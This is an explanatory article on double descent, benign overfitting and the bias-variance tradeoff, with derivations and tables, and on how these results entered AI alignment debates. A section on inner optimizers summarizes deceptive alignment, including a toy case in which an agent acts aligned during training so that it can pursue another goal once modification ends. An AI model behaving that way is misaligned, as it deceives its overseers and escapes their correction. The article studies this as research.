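# Double descent and benign overfitting in arguments about AI alignment

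## Background on overfitting and inner optimizers

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again. Benign overfitting is a related finding that a model can reproduce every mistake in its training data and still predict new cases almost as well as any model could. Learning theorists worked out both around 2018 and 2019, contradicting what most textbooks taught. People have since used both findings in arguments about AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In December 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger took double descent as evidence that large neural networks favor simple solutions, which might make them more likely to develop goals of their own.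 In 2024, other writers used the same kind of evidence to argue that such fears have little basis.

### Why larger models were supposed to do worse

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It can be trained to classify images such as those in the CIFAR-10 dataset, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. The training algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), runs some of these photographs through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to move the outputs toward the correct labels. The network's training error is the share of training images it misclassifies after training. Its test error is the share it misclassifies among images not used in training. Test error is used to estimate the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source, which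 is what people care about.

Labels can also be wrong or ambiguous, which statisticians call noise. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even the best possible classifier's predictions will not match about a tenth of the labels. A model with zero training error on such data has fit the wrong labels as well as the underlying pattern. If this makes its predictions on new data worse, the model has overfitted.

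*Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) illustrates overfitting by fitting polynomials of increasing order to 21 points from a sine curve with random noise added. The polynomial of order 2 was too inflexible to follow the curve, while the one of order 10 followed it well. The polynomial of order 20, which has 21 coefficients for the 21 points, fit the training data closely but was badly wrong between the points.

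The standard explanation comes from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on a fresh dataset $D$ each time. Write $f(x;D)$ for the resulting prediction at an input $x$, and $g(x)$ for the true average answer there. The expected squared error then splits in two:

$$E_D\big[(f(x;D)-g(x))^2\big] = \big(E_D[f(x;D)]-g(x)\big)^2 + E_D\big[(f(x;D)-E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]$$

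The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much predictions differ from one training sample to the next. Noise in the labels adds a third term that no model can remove. A model that gives the same answer whatever the training data has no variance and, usually, a lot of bias. A curve drawn through every noisy point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise, because it reproduces the noise in the sample. Geman and colleagues placed tiny networks near the first extreme and very large ones near the second, and concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." On this account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, and the practitioner has to find the size that minimizes it.

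Learning theory gave similar advice by another route. Suppose training picks a model from a finite set $H$ of candidates, using $m$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate $h$ satisfies

$$\text{true error}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log|H| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows. A network has infinitely many parameter settings, so theorists replace the count with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the set of candidates can fit arbitrary labels. For networks, such measures tend to grow with the number of parameters.

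Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that neither formula proves that large networks overfit. The decomposition shows only that bias and variance add up, and both can fall at once. The bound is an upper limit, so a model from a very large set may still perform well without a guarantee.

The evidence about networks in particular was thin from the start. In Geman and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, variance fell slightly in the largest networks, which had only 24 internal units. They attributed this to convergence problems and to stopping training early. Caruana and colleagues fitted a network with 151 weights to the same 21 points that the polynomial had overfitted and saw no significant overfitting. They cited a 1991 report that had raised similar doubts.

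Direct measurements on modern networks came much later. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, trained 50 networks at each of a range of widths, each on its own resampled training set. Bias and variance both fell as the networks widened, even with 100 training examples. The part of the variance due to the choice of training data rose slowly with width, as the classical intuition suggests, and then leveled off, but the part due to random starting parameters fell by more. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the trend was different when the researchers added depth instead of width.

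### Networks that fit random labels

By then a simpler experiment had already made the classical account look incomplete. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took standard image datasets and replaced every training label with a random one. One picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship", so the labels no longer had any meaningful relationship to the images. They then trained ordinary networks on this data without changing any settings. The networks fit the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than before, although the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down a great deal.

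| Network (CIFAR-10, no regularization) | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 percent accuracy. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of randomized labels. So the networks were learning the remaining signal while memorizing the noise.

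Regularization, the standard guard against overfitting, did not explain the good results on true labels either. It includes techniques such as penalizing large weights and adding cropped copies of the training images. The small Inception network scored 89.05 percent on the test images with both techniques and 85.75 percent without them, so regularization helped a little, but the network generalized without it.

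*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the experiment rules out one reply, that SGD may reach only a small part of what an architecture can express, so that the capacity that matters is small. If the reachable set of functions were small, it would contain nothing that fits meaningless labels, and the training error on them would have to be high. It was close to zero. The paper adds that this result undermines the usual explanation of why networks succeed, but the classical theorems remain true. They tell us when a learner has a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, and a learner with no such guarantee can still do well on the sources that occur in practice.

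### Inductive bias

All three networks in the table can memorize random labels, yet on true labels the best scores more than 30 points higher than the worst. Capacity alone can't explain this gap. Most of it comes from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training procedure reach one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Suppose that every training image shows either a red square, labeled 1, or a blue circle, labeled 0. A network could learn to answer 1 for red things or to answer 1 for squares. Both rules get every such image right, so neither more training data nor a test set of the same sort can distinguish them, but a blue square can. How the network classifies its first blue square depends entirely on its inductive bias, which comes from the architecture, the starting parameters, SGD and any penalties the designers added. This matters for everything that alignment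 writers have drawn from double descent, because double descent is a fact about test error on data from the same source as the training data, while they worry about inputs that differ from the training data, as a blue square does.

The most popular proposal is that neural networks have an inductive bias toward simplicity. Zhang and colleagues pointed to linear models as the easiest case, where SGD finds a solution with small weights even though the training objective doesn't require one. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the field has generalized too quickly from such results. The classical theorems concern the size of the set of candidate models, which can be small even if every model in it is complicated. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to good prediction.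 They add that it depends on the language of description, because a change of encoding can make a short description long.

### Inner optimizers

Alignment researchers had their own reasons to care which solution training selects. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked what happens if the selected solution is itself a search process. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the system's internal structure rather than its results, so a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because it does no searching.

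SGD is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for parameter settings that score well on the objective the programmers chose. The paper calls it the base optimizer. A trained network that runs its own search, for example by looking ahead through possible moves in a game, is an inner optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer" in the paper). Its objective results from training rather than being written by a programmer, and it may differ from the objective used in training.

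"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the danger with a maze. A network earns a reward for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. The paper calls this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the inner objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. A classifier faces the same ambiguity when color and shape both predict the label in training, but here the ambiguity is about a goal.

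"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment, which later writers often call scheming, as the most worrying case. A deceptively aligned inner optimizer behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards. The paper gives three conditions for this: the system's objective must extend past the next update to its parameters, the system must have some model of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

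A toy case shows why an agent might act aligned during training. The agent will run through a small grid five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. An agent that knew all this would therefore best achieve its objective by looking aligned at first. The example assumes that knowledge, and the authors say it is unclear when training would favor objectives that extend across updates.

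### The claim about simplicity

The paper gives compression as one reason training might produce an inner optimizer. A network that must find its way through one long, complicated maze could store every turn, which takes a long description, or it could contain a general method for finding paths through mazes, which takes a fairly short one. A training procedure that favors short descriptions might therefore arrive at the general method, which is a search, even though it used only one maze. According to the paper, this effect should be strongest in tasks whose details vary endlessly but share a common structure, such as chess or Go.

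They apply the same reasoning to goals. Many more objectives match the intended one on the training data than match it everywhere, so some that match only on the training data will probably be simpler to specify than the intended one. A preference for simplicity would then favor inner optimizers and, among them, the pseudo-aligned ones.

The argument depends on training having such a preference, and the paper lists several possible sources. Designers may impose it by adding penalties on the weights or by making parts of the network share weights. It may be implicit in the architecture, since earlier work cited in the paper shows that networks tend to fit simple functions even without regularization. It may also come from limited network size, because compressed policies (rules for choosing actions) get more performance out of the same space. However, search takes time to run, so training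 that rewards speed would favor stored answers. The paper calls it "less clear" how far realistic training selects for inner optimizers.

The argument that limited capacity favors inner optimizers has held up poorly. Zhang and colleagues had already shown that ordinary networks have enough capacity to memorize all or nearly all of a million arbitrary labels. A network like that could store a huge number of special-purpose rules without compressing them into a search. Larger networks do widen the range of algorithms that training might find, including search, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts this as a reason to expect more inner optimizers in larger models. But greater size also removes one reason to expect training to produce compressed algorithms.

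Hubinger believes that even very large models favor simple functions. If they do, the preference has to come from the training procedure, since limited capacity no longer forces the network to be simple. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that deep learning works as well as it does because it selects simple functions from very large spaces of possible ones, though he conceded that nobody has a really good measure of simplicity for neural networks. He had already cited double descent as evidence that the preference persists in very large models, within six months of the 2019 paper.

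## What double descent is and why it happens

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They plotted test error against model size for several kinds of model, going well past the interpolation threshold, which is the model size, training time or dataset size at which a training procedure can just fit its training data perfectly. Models short of the threshold are underparameterized, and models that can fit the training data with capacity to spare are overparameterized. The textbook U-shaped curve describes the underparameterized models. Belkin and colleagues found that test error falls a second time past the threshold, often to below the bottom of the U.

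The pattern wasn't new. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier. Belkin and colleagues suggest that so few people had noticed it because statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features, or else used regularization, which flattens the peak. Another reason they give is that in neural networks the peak covers such a narrow range of sizes that a coarse search can miss it.

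### The original experiments

The cleanest of their experiments used random Fourier features, a model partway between linear regression and a neural network. Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency, and the prediction for an image $x$ is a weighted sum of $N$ of them:

$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\, e^{i\langle v_k, x\rangle}$$

The random vectors $v_k$ stay fixed, and training chooses only the weights $a_k$, by least squares. If there are fewer features than training examples, one choice of weights fits best. If there are more, infinitely many choices fit the data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues took the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this model, SGD starting from zero reaches the same solution.

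They trained it on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As the number of features grew, test error followed a U-shaped curve, rising sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. Error was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, which can be computed directly. The curves had the same shape for color photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

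The size of the weights also peaked at the threshold and then shrank. Belkin and colleagues think this shrinking explains the second descent. More features offer more ways to fit the data exactly, so the smallest weights that fit it exactly get smaller, and in these models smaller weights mean a smoother function. They illustrated this by fitting ten points on a line using a related kind of random feature. With 40 features, the curve through the points was jagged and its weights had a rescaled norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve was smoother and the norm was about 159.

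Belkin and colleagues trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes, which corresponds to roughly 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, because small networks are hard to train and their results otherwise vary a lot. Above it, they started each network from random weights. When they used random weights throughout, the results were noisier but the peak in test error was still there.

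The position of that threshold may not carry over to other setups. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports training one-hidden-layer networks on 100 to 60,000 MNIST digits with a different optimizer. Test error kept falling as the networks widened, with no peak. The paper's explanation is that ten or fewer hidden units were enough to fit the training data, so every network of interest was past the peak. But a network with ten hidden units has about 8,000 parameters, and for 60,000 digits the earlier rule would put the threshold at 600,000 parameters. Either the rule fails for this kind of training or the smallest networks had not quite fit their data.

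Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in decision trees, which classify an example by a chain of yes-or-no questions. They first grew a single tree until it fit all 10,000 training examples, at which point it could grow no further. To add more parameters, they averaged the predictions of more and more full-grown trees, and test error fell again. The horizontal axis of their plot therefore counts the leaves of one tree up to the peak and the number of trees after it, a choice that critics later objected to.

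### Double descent in deep networks

A year later, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in the kinds of networks practitioners were using, in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet18s and plain five-layer convolutional networks to classify images, and transformers to translate text, varying the width within each family. They trained the image classifiers for a very long time, either 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with the Adam optimizer or 500,000 steps with SGD.

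Counting parameters doesn't tell you where the threshold is for such networks, because the same network can fit more examples if it trains for longer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples on which it gets close to zero training error:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(T) = \max\{\, n : E_{S \sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

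Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples from the distribution $D$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1. They hypothesize that when the effective model complexity is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, any change that raises it will lower test error. When the two numbers are close, the same change might raise or lower test error.

"Deep Double Descent" describes its hypothesis as informal. It offers no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ and no formal account of how far "well below" or "well above" has to be. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because if test error rises somewhere unexpected, a defender can reply that the critical zone is wide there. The best evidence for it is that the peak shifted toward larger networks, as predicted, when more label noise, more training examples or data augmentation (training on altered copies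 of the images) made the data harder to fit.

The hypothesis also predicts double descent along axes other than model size. If a large network trains for long enough, it crosses the threshold during training, and its test error may fall, rise and fall again. Nakkiran and colleagues found this and called it epoch-wise double descent. In medium-sized networks that barely reached zero training error, test error fell and then rose without falling again, so stopping early was best for them.

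Adding training data moves a network from overparameterized toward underparameterized, and may carry it into the peak in test error. Some sizes of transformer translating German into English had higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. The effect was milder for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where four times as much data didn't help within a range of model sizes.

In most of their image experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced a fixed share of the training labels with random incorrect ones. The table shows where they found a peak with and without these incorrect labels.

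| Dataset and network | Added label noise | Peak as the model grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | none | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

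The model-wise peak can appear without added noise, particularly on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. OpenAI, where some of the work was done, described the peak in that case as "smaller and easy to miss." The epoch-wise peak appeared only when noise was added.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the peak in test error comes from anything in the labels that the model can't capture, and that random noise is only a convenient way to add more of it. Suppose a fixed rule scrambles some of the labels, but the rule is too intricate for any network in the family to learn. An ideal predictor that knew the rule would make no extra mistakes, yet the networks would behave just as if the labels were random.

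In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent of the labels wrong. For its first 100 epochs, the seven-layer network learned only the correctly labeled images. Between 100 and about 7,000 epochs, it fit the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell until training ended at 100,000 epochs. The two smaller networks had no second descent even after a million epochs, although by the end they fit the wrong labels about as well, so fitting the wrong labels isn't enough to cause a second descent.

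Kubo and colleagues suggest that the network recovers because it learns to process mislabeled images separately. In the later layers, the average activity for correctly labeled frogs grew less and less similar to the average activity for mislabeled ones. But this happened to about the same degree in the five-layer network, which never had a double descent, so separation can't fully explain the recovery. The results for their smaller networks are also hard to reconcile with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that medium-sized networks overfit and the smallest ones improve steadily. In Kubo and colleagues' experiments, test loss rose in the smallest network but not in the middle one.

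### The peak in linear regression

Nobody has a full explanation of double descent in deep networks, but in linear regression one can derive the peak exactly. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each with $p$ features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each label is the sum of the features weighted by the true coefficients $b$, plus random noise with variance $s$. If the examples are the rows of a matrix $X$, the labels are $y = Xb + e$, where $e$ is the vector of noise terms. If training produces an estimate $\hat b$, its expected squared error on a new example is $s + |\hat b - b|^2$. Only the second term, the excess error, depends on the estimate.

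With fewer features than examples, least squares gives

$$\hat b - b = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top e$$

All the error comes from the noise. The error's expected squared length is $s$ times the expected sum of the $p$ diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For normally distributed features, each entry averages $1/(n-p-1)$.

With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$, and its error has two parts:

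$$\hat b - b = -(I - \Pi)\,b + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} e$$

Here $\Pi$ projects onto the $n$-dimensional space that the training examples span. The model learns nothing about the part of $b$ outside this space and sets it to zero. A random $n$-dimensional space contains on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $b$, so the model loses $1 - n/p$ of it. The noise part works as before with $n$ and $p$ exchanged. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add:

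$$E|\hat b - b|^2 = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s\,p}{n-p-1} & p < n-1 \\[2ex] |b|^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right) + \dfrac{s\,n}{p-n-1} & p > n+1 \end{cases}$$

The expected error is infinite for $p$ from $n-1$ to $n+1$. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves a more general version, which also covers models that leave out some of the relevant features. The next table gives the values for 20 examples, with $s = 1$ and $|b|^2 = 1$.

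| Features $p$ | Error from the lost part of $b$ | Error from noise | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 18 | 0 | 18.00 | 18.00 |
| 22 | 0.09 | 20.00 | 20.09 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

One can read the table as a single problem in which only the first five features carry information. The model with 200 features has slightly lower error than the one with ten, but the one with five has much lower error than either. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of $|b|^2$, which is 1. The error does fall a second time here, but it ends up no lower than that.

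Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that the best model is typically underparameterized when the features are independent and the model includes all the relevant ones. As the number of features grows, the error approaches that of always predicting zero.

Overparameterized models do better under other conditions. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider 100 features that all matter a little, 40 training examples, and a modeler who picks features at random because nobody knows which are most useful. With $|b|^2 = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.04, the expected squared error (noise included) is 1.04 with no features and 0.67 with all 100, and no model with 40 features or fewer does as well as the full one. If the modeler could add features in order of importance, the best model would again be a small one. Hastie and colleagues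 describe another favorable case, where a few hidden factors drive both the features and the labels. Each new feature is then another noisy measurement of those factors, and error can keep falling however many features the modeler adds. Image data is plausibly closer to this case than to the one in the table.

The peak can also occur in linear models without label noise. In the general formula, relevant features that the model omits add to the error exactly as noise does. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also analyzed a model that fits waves to noiseless data at points on a circle, and proved that the error becomes infinite around $p = n$. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends this analysis.

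### Why one more example can hurt

A case with two features shows what goes wrong at the threshold. Suppose the true coefficients are $(1, 1)$. The first training example has features $(-1, 3)$ and label 3, and the second has features $(0, 1)$ and label 0. Without noise, the labels would be 2 and 1, so each is off by one.

With both examples, there are as many equations as unknowns, and the only exact fit is $(-3, 0)$. Its squared distance from the truth is $4^2 + 1^2 = 17$. If we drop the second example, infinitely many coefficient pairs fit the first, and the minimum-norm solution is $(-0.3, 0.9)$. Its squared distance from the truth is $1.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.7$, a tenth as large.

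The second example does so much damage because it is almost a repeat of the first. About 95 percent of its length lies along the direction $(-1, 3)$, and only a component of length 0.32 lies in a new direction. The one-example fit predicts 0.9 for it, but the label is 0. The coefficients can move only in the new direction if the first prediction is to stay the same. They have to move by $0.9/0.32$, or about 2.8, to change the second prediction by 0.9, so a small error in a label causes a large error in the coefficients.

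*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that the same thing happens on a larger scale. In a simulation with 1,000 features and little noise, test error first fell as examples were added, then rose to a peak at 1,000 examples, and fell again. When the number of examples is just short of the number of features, nearly all of a new example lies within the space that the earlier ones already span. The small remaining part gives the model a new direction to fit but hardly any information about it. This is less of a problem with far fewer examples than features, because a new example then lies mostly outside that space, and with far more, because every direction already has plenty of data.

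Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, turned this into three conditions. One can break the training inputs down into perpendicular directions and measure how much they vary along each, with numbers called singular values. The part of a prediction's error that causes the peak is then a sum over these directions:

$$\sum_r \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x_{\text{test}} \cdot v_r)\,(u_r \cdot E)$$

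The first factor is large if the training inputs vary only slightly in direction $r$, so that the singular value $\sigma_r$ is small but not zero. The second is large if the test example lies far out in that direction. The third is large if the part of the labels that even the best linear model can't explain, $E$, lines up with it. The peak occurs only when all three are large. In the two-point example, the singular values are 3.30 and 0.30, and the small one accounts for nearly all of the squared error of 17.

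Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on three real datasets, about life expectancy, house prices and diabetes. They removed one condition at a time by deleting the small singular values, projecting the test examples onto directions in which the training data varied, or replacing the labels with the predictions of the best linear model, so that a linear model could fit them exactly. Each change eliminated the peak on every dataset. This is stronger evidence than a curve of the right shape, because it shows that each condition is necessary, at least for linear regression.

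### Variance and inductive bias

In the older theory's terms, the peak is a peak in variance. Near the threshold, the fit depends heavily on the particular examples and noise in the training set. Hastie and colleagues explain that variance falls again with more features because the model can fit the same labels using more coefficients, each of which can be smaller. The solution therefore behaves as if it were more regularized.

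Averaging should then help most near the peak, because it cancels out variation between models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNet18s, each with its own random label noise, and combined their predictions by vote. This lowered test error most for networks around the threshold. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) cites a more thorough version, in which Bayesian averaging over many different solutions removed double descent entirely. This fits Neal and colleagues' finding that variance fell as their networks widened.

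But low variance only helps if the solutions are close to the truth, which depends on the inductive bias. Caruana and colleagues' overfitted polynomial of order 20 was exactly at the threshold. In a blog post about their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues used gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000 to a similar set of noisy points. It passed through every point and still followed the true curve closely.

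A reader pointed out in the comments that this depended on how the authors had scaled the terms. The polynomials they used get smaller as their degree rises, so a high-degree term needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. A method that keeps coefficients small therefore avoids high-degree terms. When the reader rescaled all the terms to the same size, the high-degree fit was badly overfitted. The authors repeated this and agreed that the scaling mattered a great deal. They also noted that the new curve was fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes at the data points, and still had much lower test error than the fit at the threshold.

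Rescaling the terms changes which of the perfect fits has the smallest coefficients, while the available polynomials and the number of parameters stay the same. Extra parameters therefore make a good solution possible, but whether training finds it depends on whether small parameters correspond to something true of the data. For deep networks, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that SGD leads to good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand."

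### How regularization and early stopping remove the peak

If the peak comes from fitting noise through directions with hardly any data, a method that avoids this shouldn't have a peak. Ridge regression is the simplest such method. It adds a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, so it no longer fits the training data exactly. Hastie and colleagues show that with independent features, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples, and its error has no spike at the threshold. Cross-validation, which tests the model on held-out parts of the training data, can find a suitable penalty.

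The effect on the earlier table is drastic. For large problems with the same ratio of signal to noise, the excess error of optimally tuned ridge regression is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2}-1}{2\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{n}$$

This gives 0.41 for half as many features as examples, 0.62 at the threshold, 0.78 for twice as many and 0.95 for ten times as many. The peak and the second descent are gone, and each irrelevant feature makes the model a little worse, which matches the textbook account. But Hastie and colleagues find that when a few hidden factors drive the data and there are very many features, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so fitting the training data perfectly is optimal.

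Stopping training early has much the same effect, since gradient descent first fits the directions in which the data vary a lot and takes a long time to fit the others. Most of the peaks in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments disappeared when they stopped each network at its best point, and more data then never hurt. They regard this as consistent with their hypothesis, because a network stopped before it fits its training data never reaches the threshold. The one exception was ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 without added noise, which still had a model-wise peak with the best possible stopping time. They also varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for a network of fixed size. Test error went through a double descent as they weakened the penalty, so a penalty can keep a network away from the peak, but a badly chosen one can put it there.

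*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that double descent has little direct relevance to practice, because we shouldn't expect to see it when using common techniques such as early stopping. This seems right about the peak. It's a weaker point against the second descent, since large networks with little or no regularization do generalize well, and that still needs an explanation.

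### The "U-turn" critique

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) accept the curves that Belkin and colleagues plotted for models other than neural networks, but deny that these curves contradict the textbook account. They argue that each plot combines two different ways of adding parameters, and that the second descent starts where the plot switches from one to the other.

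Double descent is easiest to explain in decision trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the size and number of trees separately. Test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as they grew a fixed number of trees larger, and it fell and then leveled off as they averaged more trees of a fixed size. They could move the peak in test error by switching earlier from growing the trees to adding more of them, and could even remove it. They found the same for boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Belkin and colleagues had added rounds of boosting until the training error was about zero and then averaged several boosted models.

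Linear regression on random Fourier features is a harder case because the experimenter only adds features. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step compresses all the features into $n$ combinations without using the labels. The second fits an ordinary regression to those combinations. Past the threshold, the labels still determine only $n$ coefficients, and extra features only improve the combinations. By controlling the two steps separately, Curth and colleagues got a standard curve from each. They could also move the peak, including beyond $p = n$, or produce several peaks.

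They also propose a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses when it predicts new examples. When error is plotted against this measure, the double descent curves fold back into U shapes, because the effective number stops rising at the threshold. They offer another reason why statisticians missed the second descent. Classical work often measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels. A model that fits its training data perfectly repeats the old labels at those inputs however many parameters it has, so adding parameters past the threshold can't reduce this error.

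The critique is convincing about trees and boosting, where the peak is an artifact of the order in which the experimenters added parameters. For regression, it is more about how to describe the peak. Anyone who keeps adding features and takes the minimum-norm solution will get a peak at $p = n$, however the axis is labeled. Curth and colleagues show that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity past that point, which Belkin and colleagues had more or less said when they attributed the second descent to smaller weights.

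Their paper doesn't cover neural networks, where the experimenter doesn't obviously switch methods at the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to networks by approximating training as a long series of small linear steps. Past the threshold, networks with more raw parameters did not use more effective parameters on unseen CIFAR-10 images. However, the measure describes how strongly a network's predictions depend on individual training labels, so a network could score low on it and still compute something quite complex.

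## Benign overfitting and its use in theories of weak supervision

A training procedure overfits benignly if it fits noisy training data perfectly and its test error still approaches the best achievable as the dataset grows. Benign overfitting concerns how well a perfect fit predicts, while double descent concerns the shape of the test error curve, and either can occur without the other. Linear regression with independent features of equal variance shows double descent, but with 200 features and 20 examples it did no better than always predicting zero, so its overfitting isn't benign. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of benign overfitting without double descent. One form of kernel smoothing predicts a weighted average of the training labels, and the weight on a label grows without limit as the new input approaches that training example.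 This method fits every label exactly at any dataset size, so there is no threshold at which its test error would peak, and that error approaches the best achievable as the dataset grows.

### Where the noise goes in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly. This depends mostly on how much the inputs vary in different directions. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the data's covariance matrix measure the variance along perpendicular, uncorrelated directions.

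Bartlett and colleagues set aside the $k$ strongest directions and describe the rest with two "effective ranks":

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. If a few of them dominate, both ranks are much smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least some constant times the number of examples $n$. The directions after $k^*$ are then so numerous, and so similar in strength, that $n$ examples can't reveal much about any of them. If $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the expected excess error due to label noise of variance $s$ is, up to constant factors,

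$$s\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

The first term is roughly the error ordinary least squares would have from estimating $k^*$ coefficients. The second is the error from fitting the rest of the noise. A perfect fit must reproduce all $n$ noise values, and the minimum-norm solution does this mainly with small coefficients on very many weak directions. A new example has only a tiny, unrelated component in each of these directions, so their contributions to its prediction nearly cancel.

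The weak directions can also absorb the signal, so benign overfitting requires $r_0$ to be small compared with $n$. If all $p$ directions have equal variance, $r_0$ and $R_0$ both equal $p$, so $p$ would have to be both much smaller than $n$ to preserve the signal and much larger than $n$ to hide the noise. This is why the earlier model with 200 features hid most of the noise but lost most of the signal.

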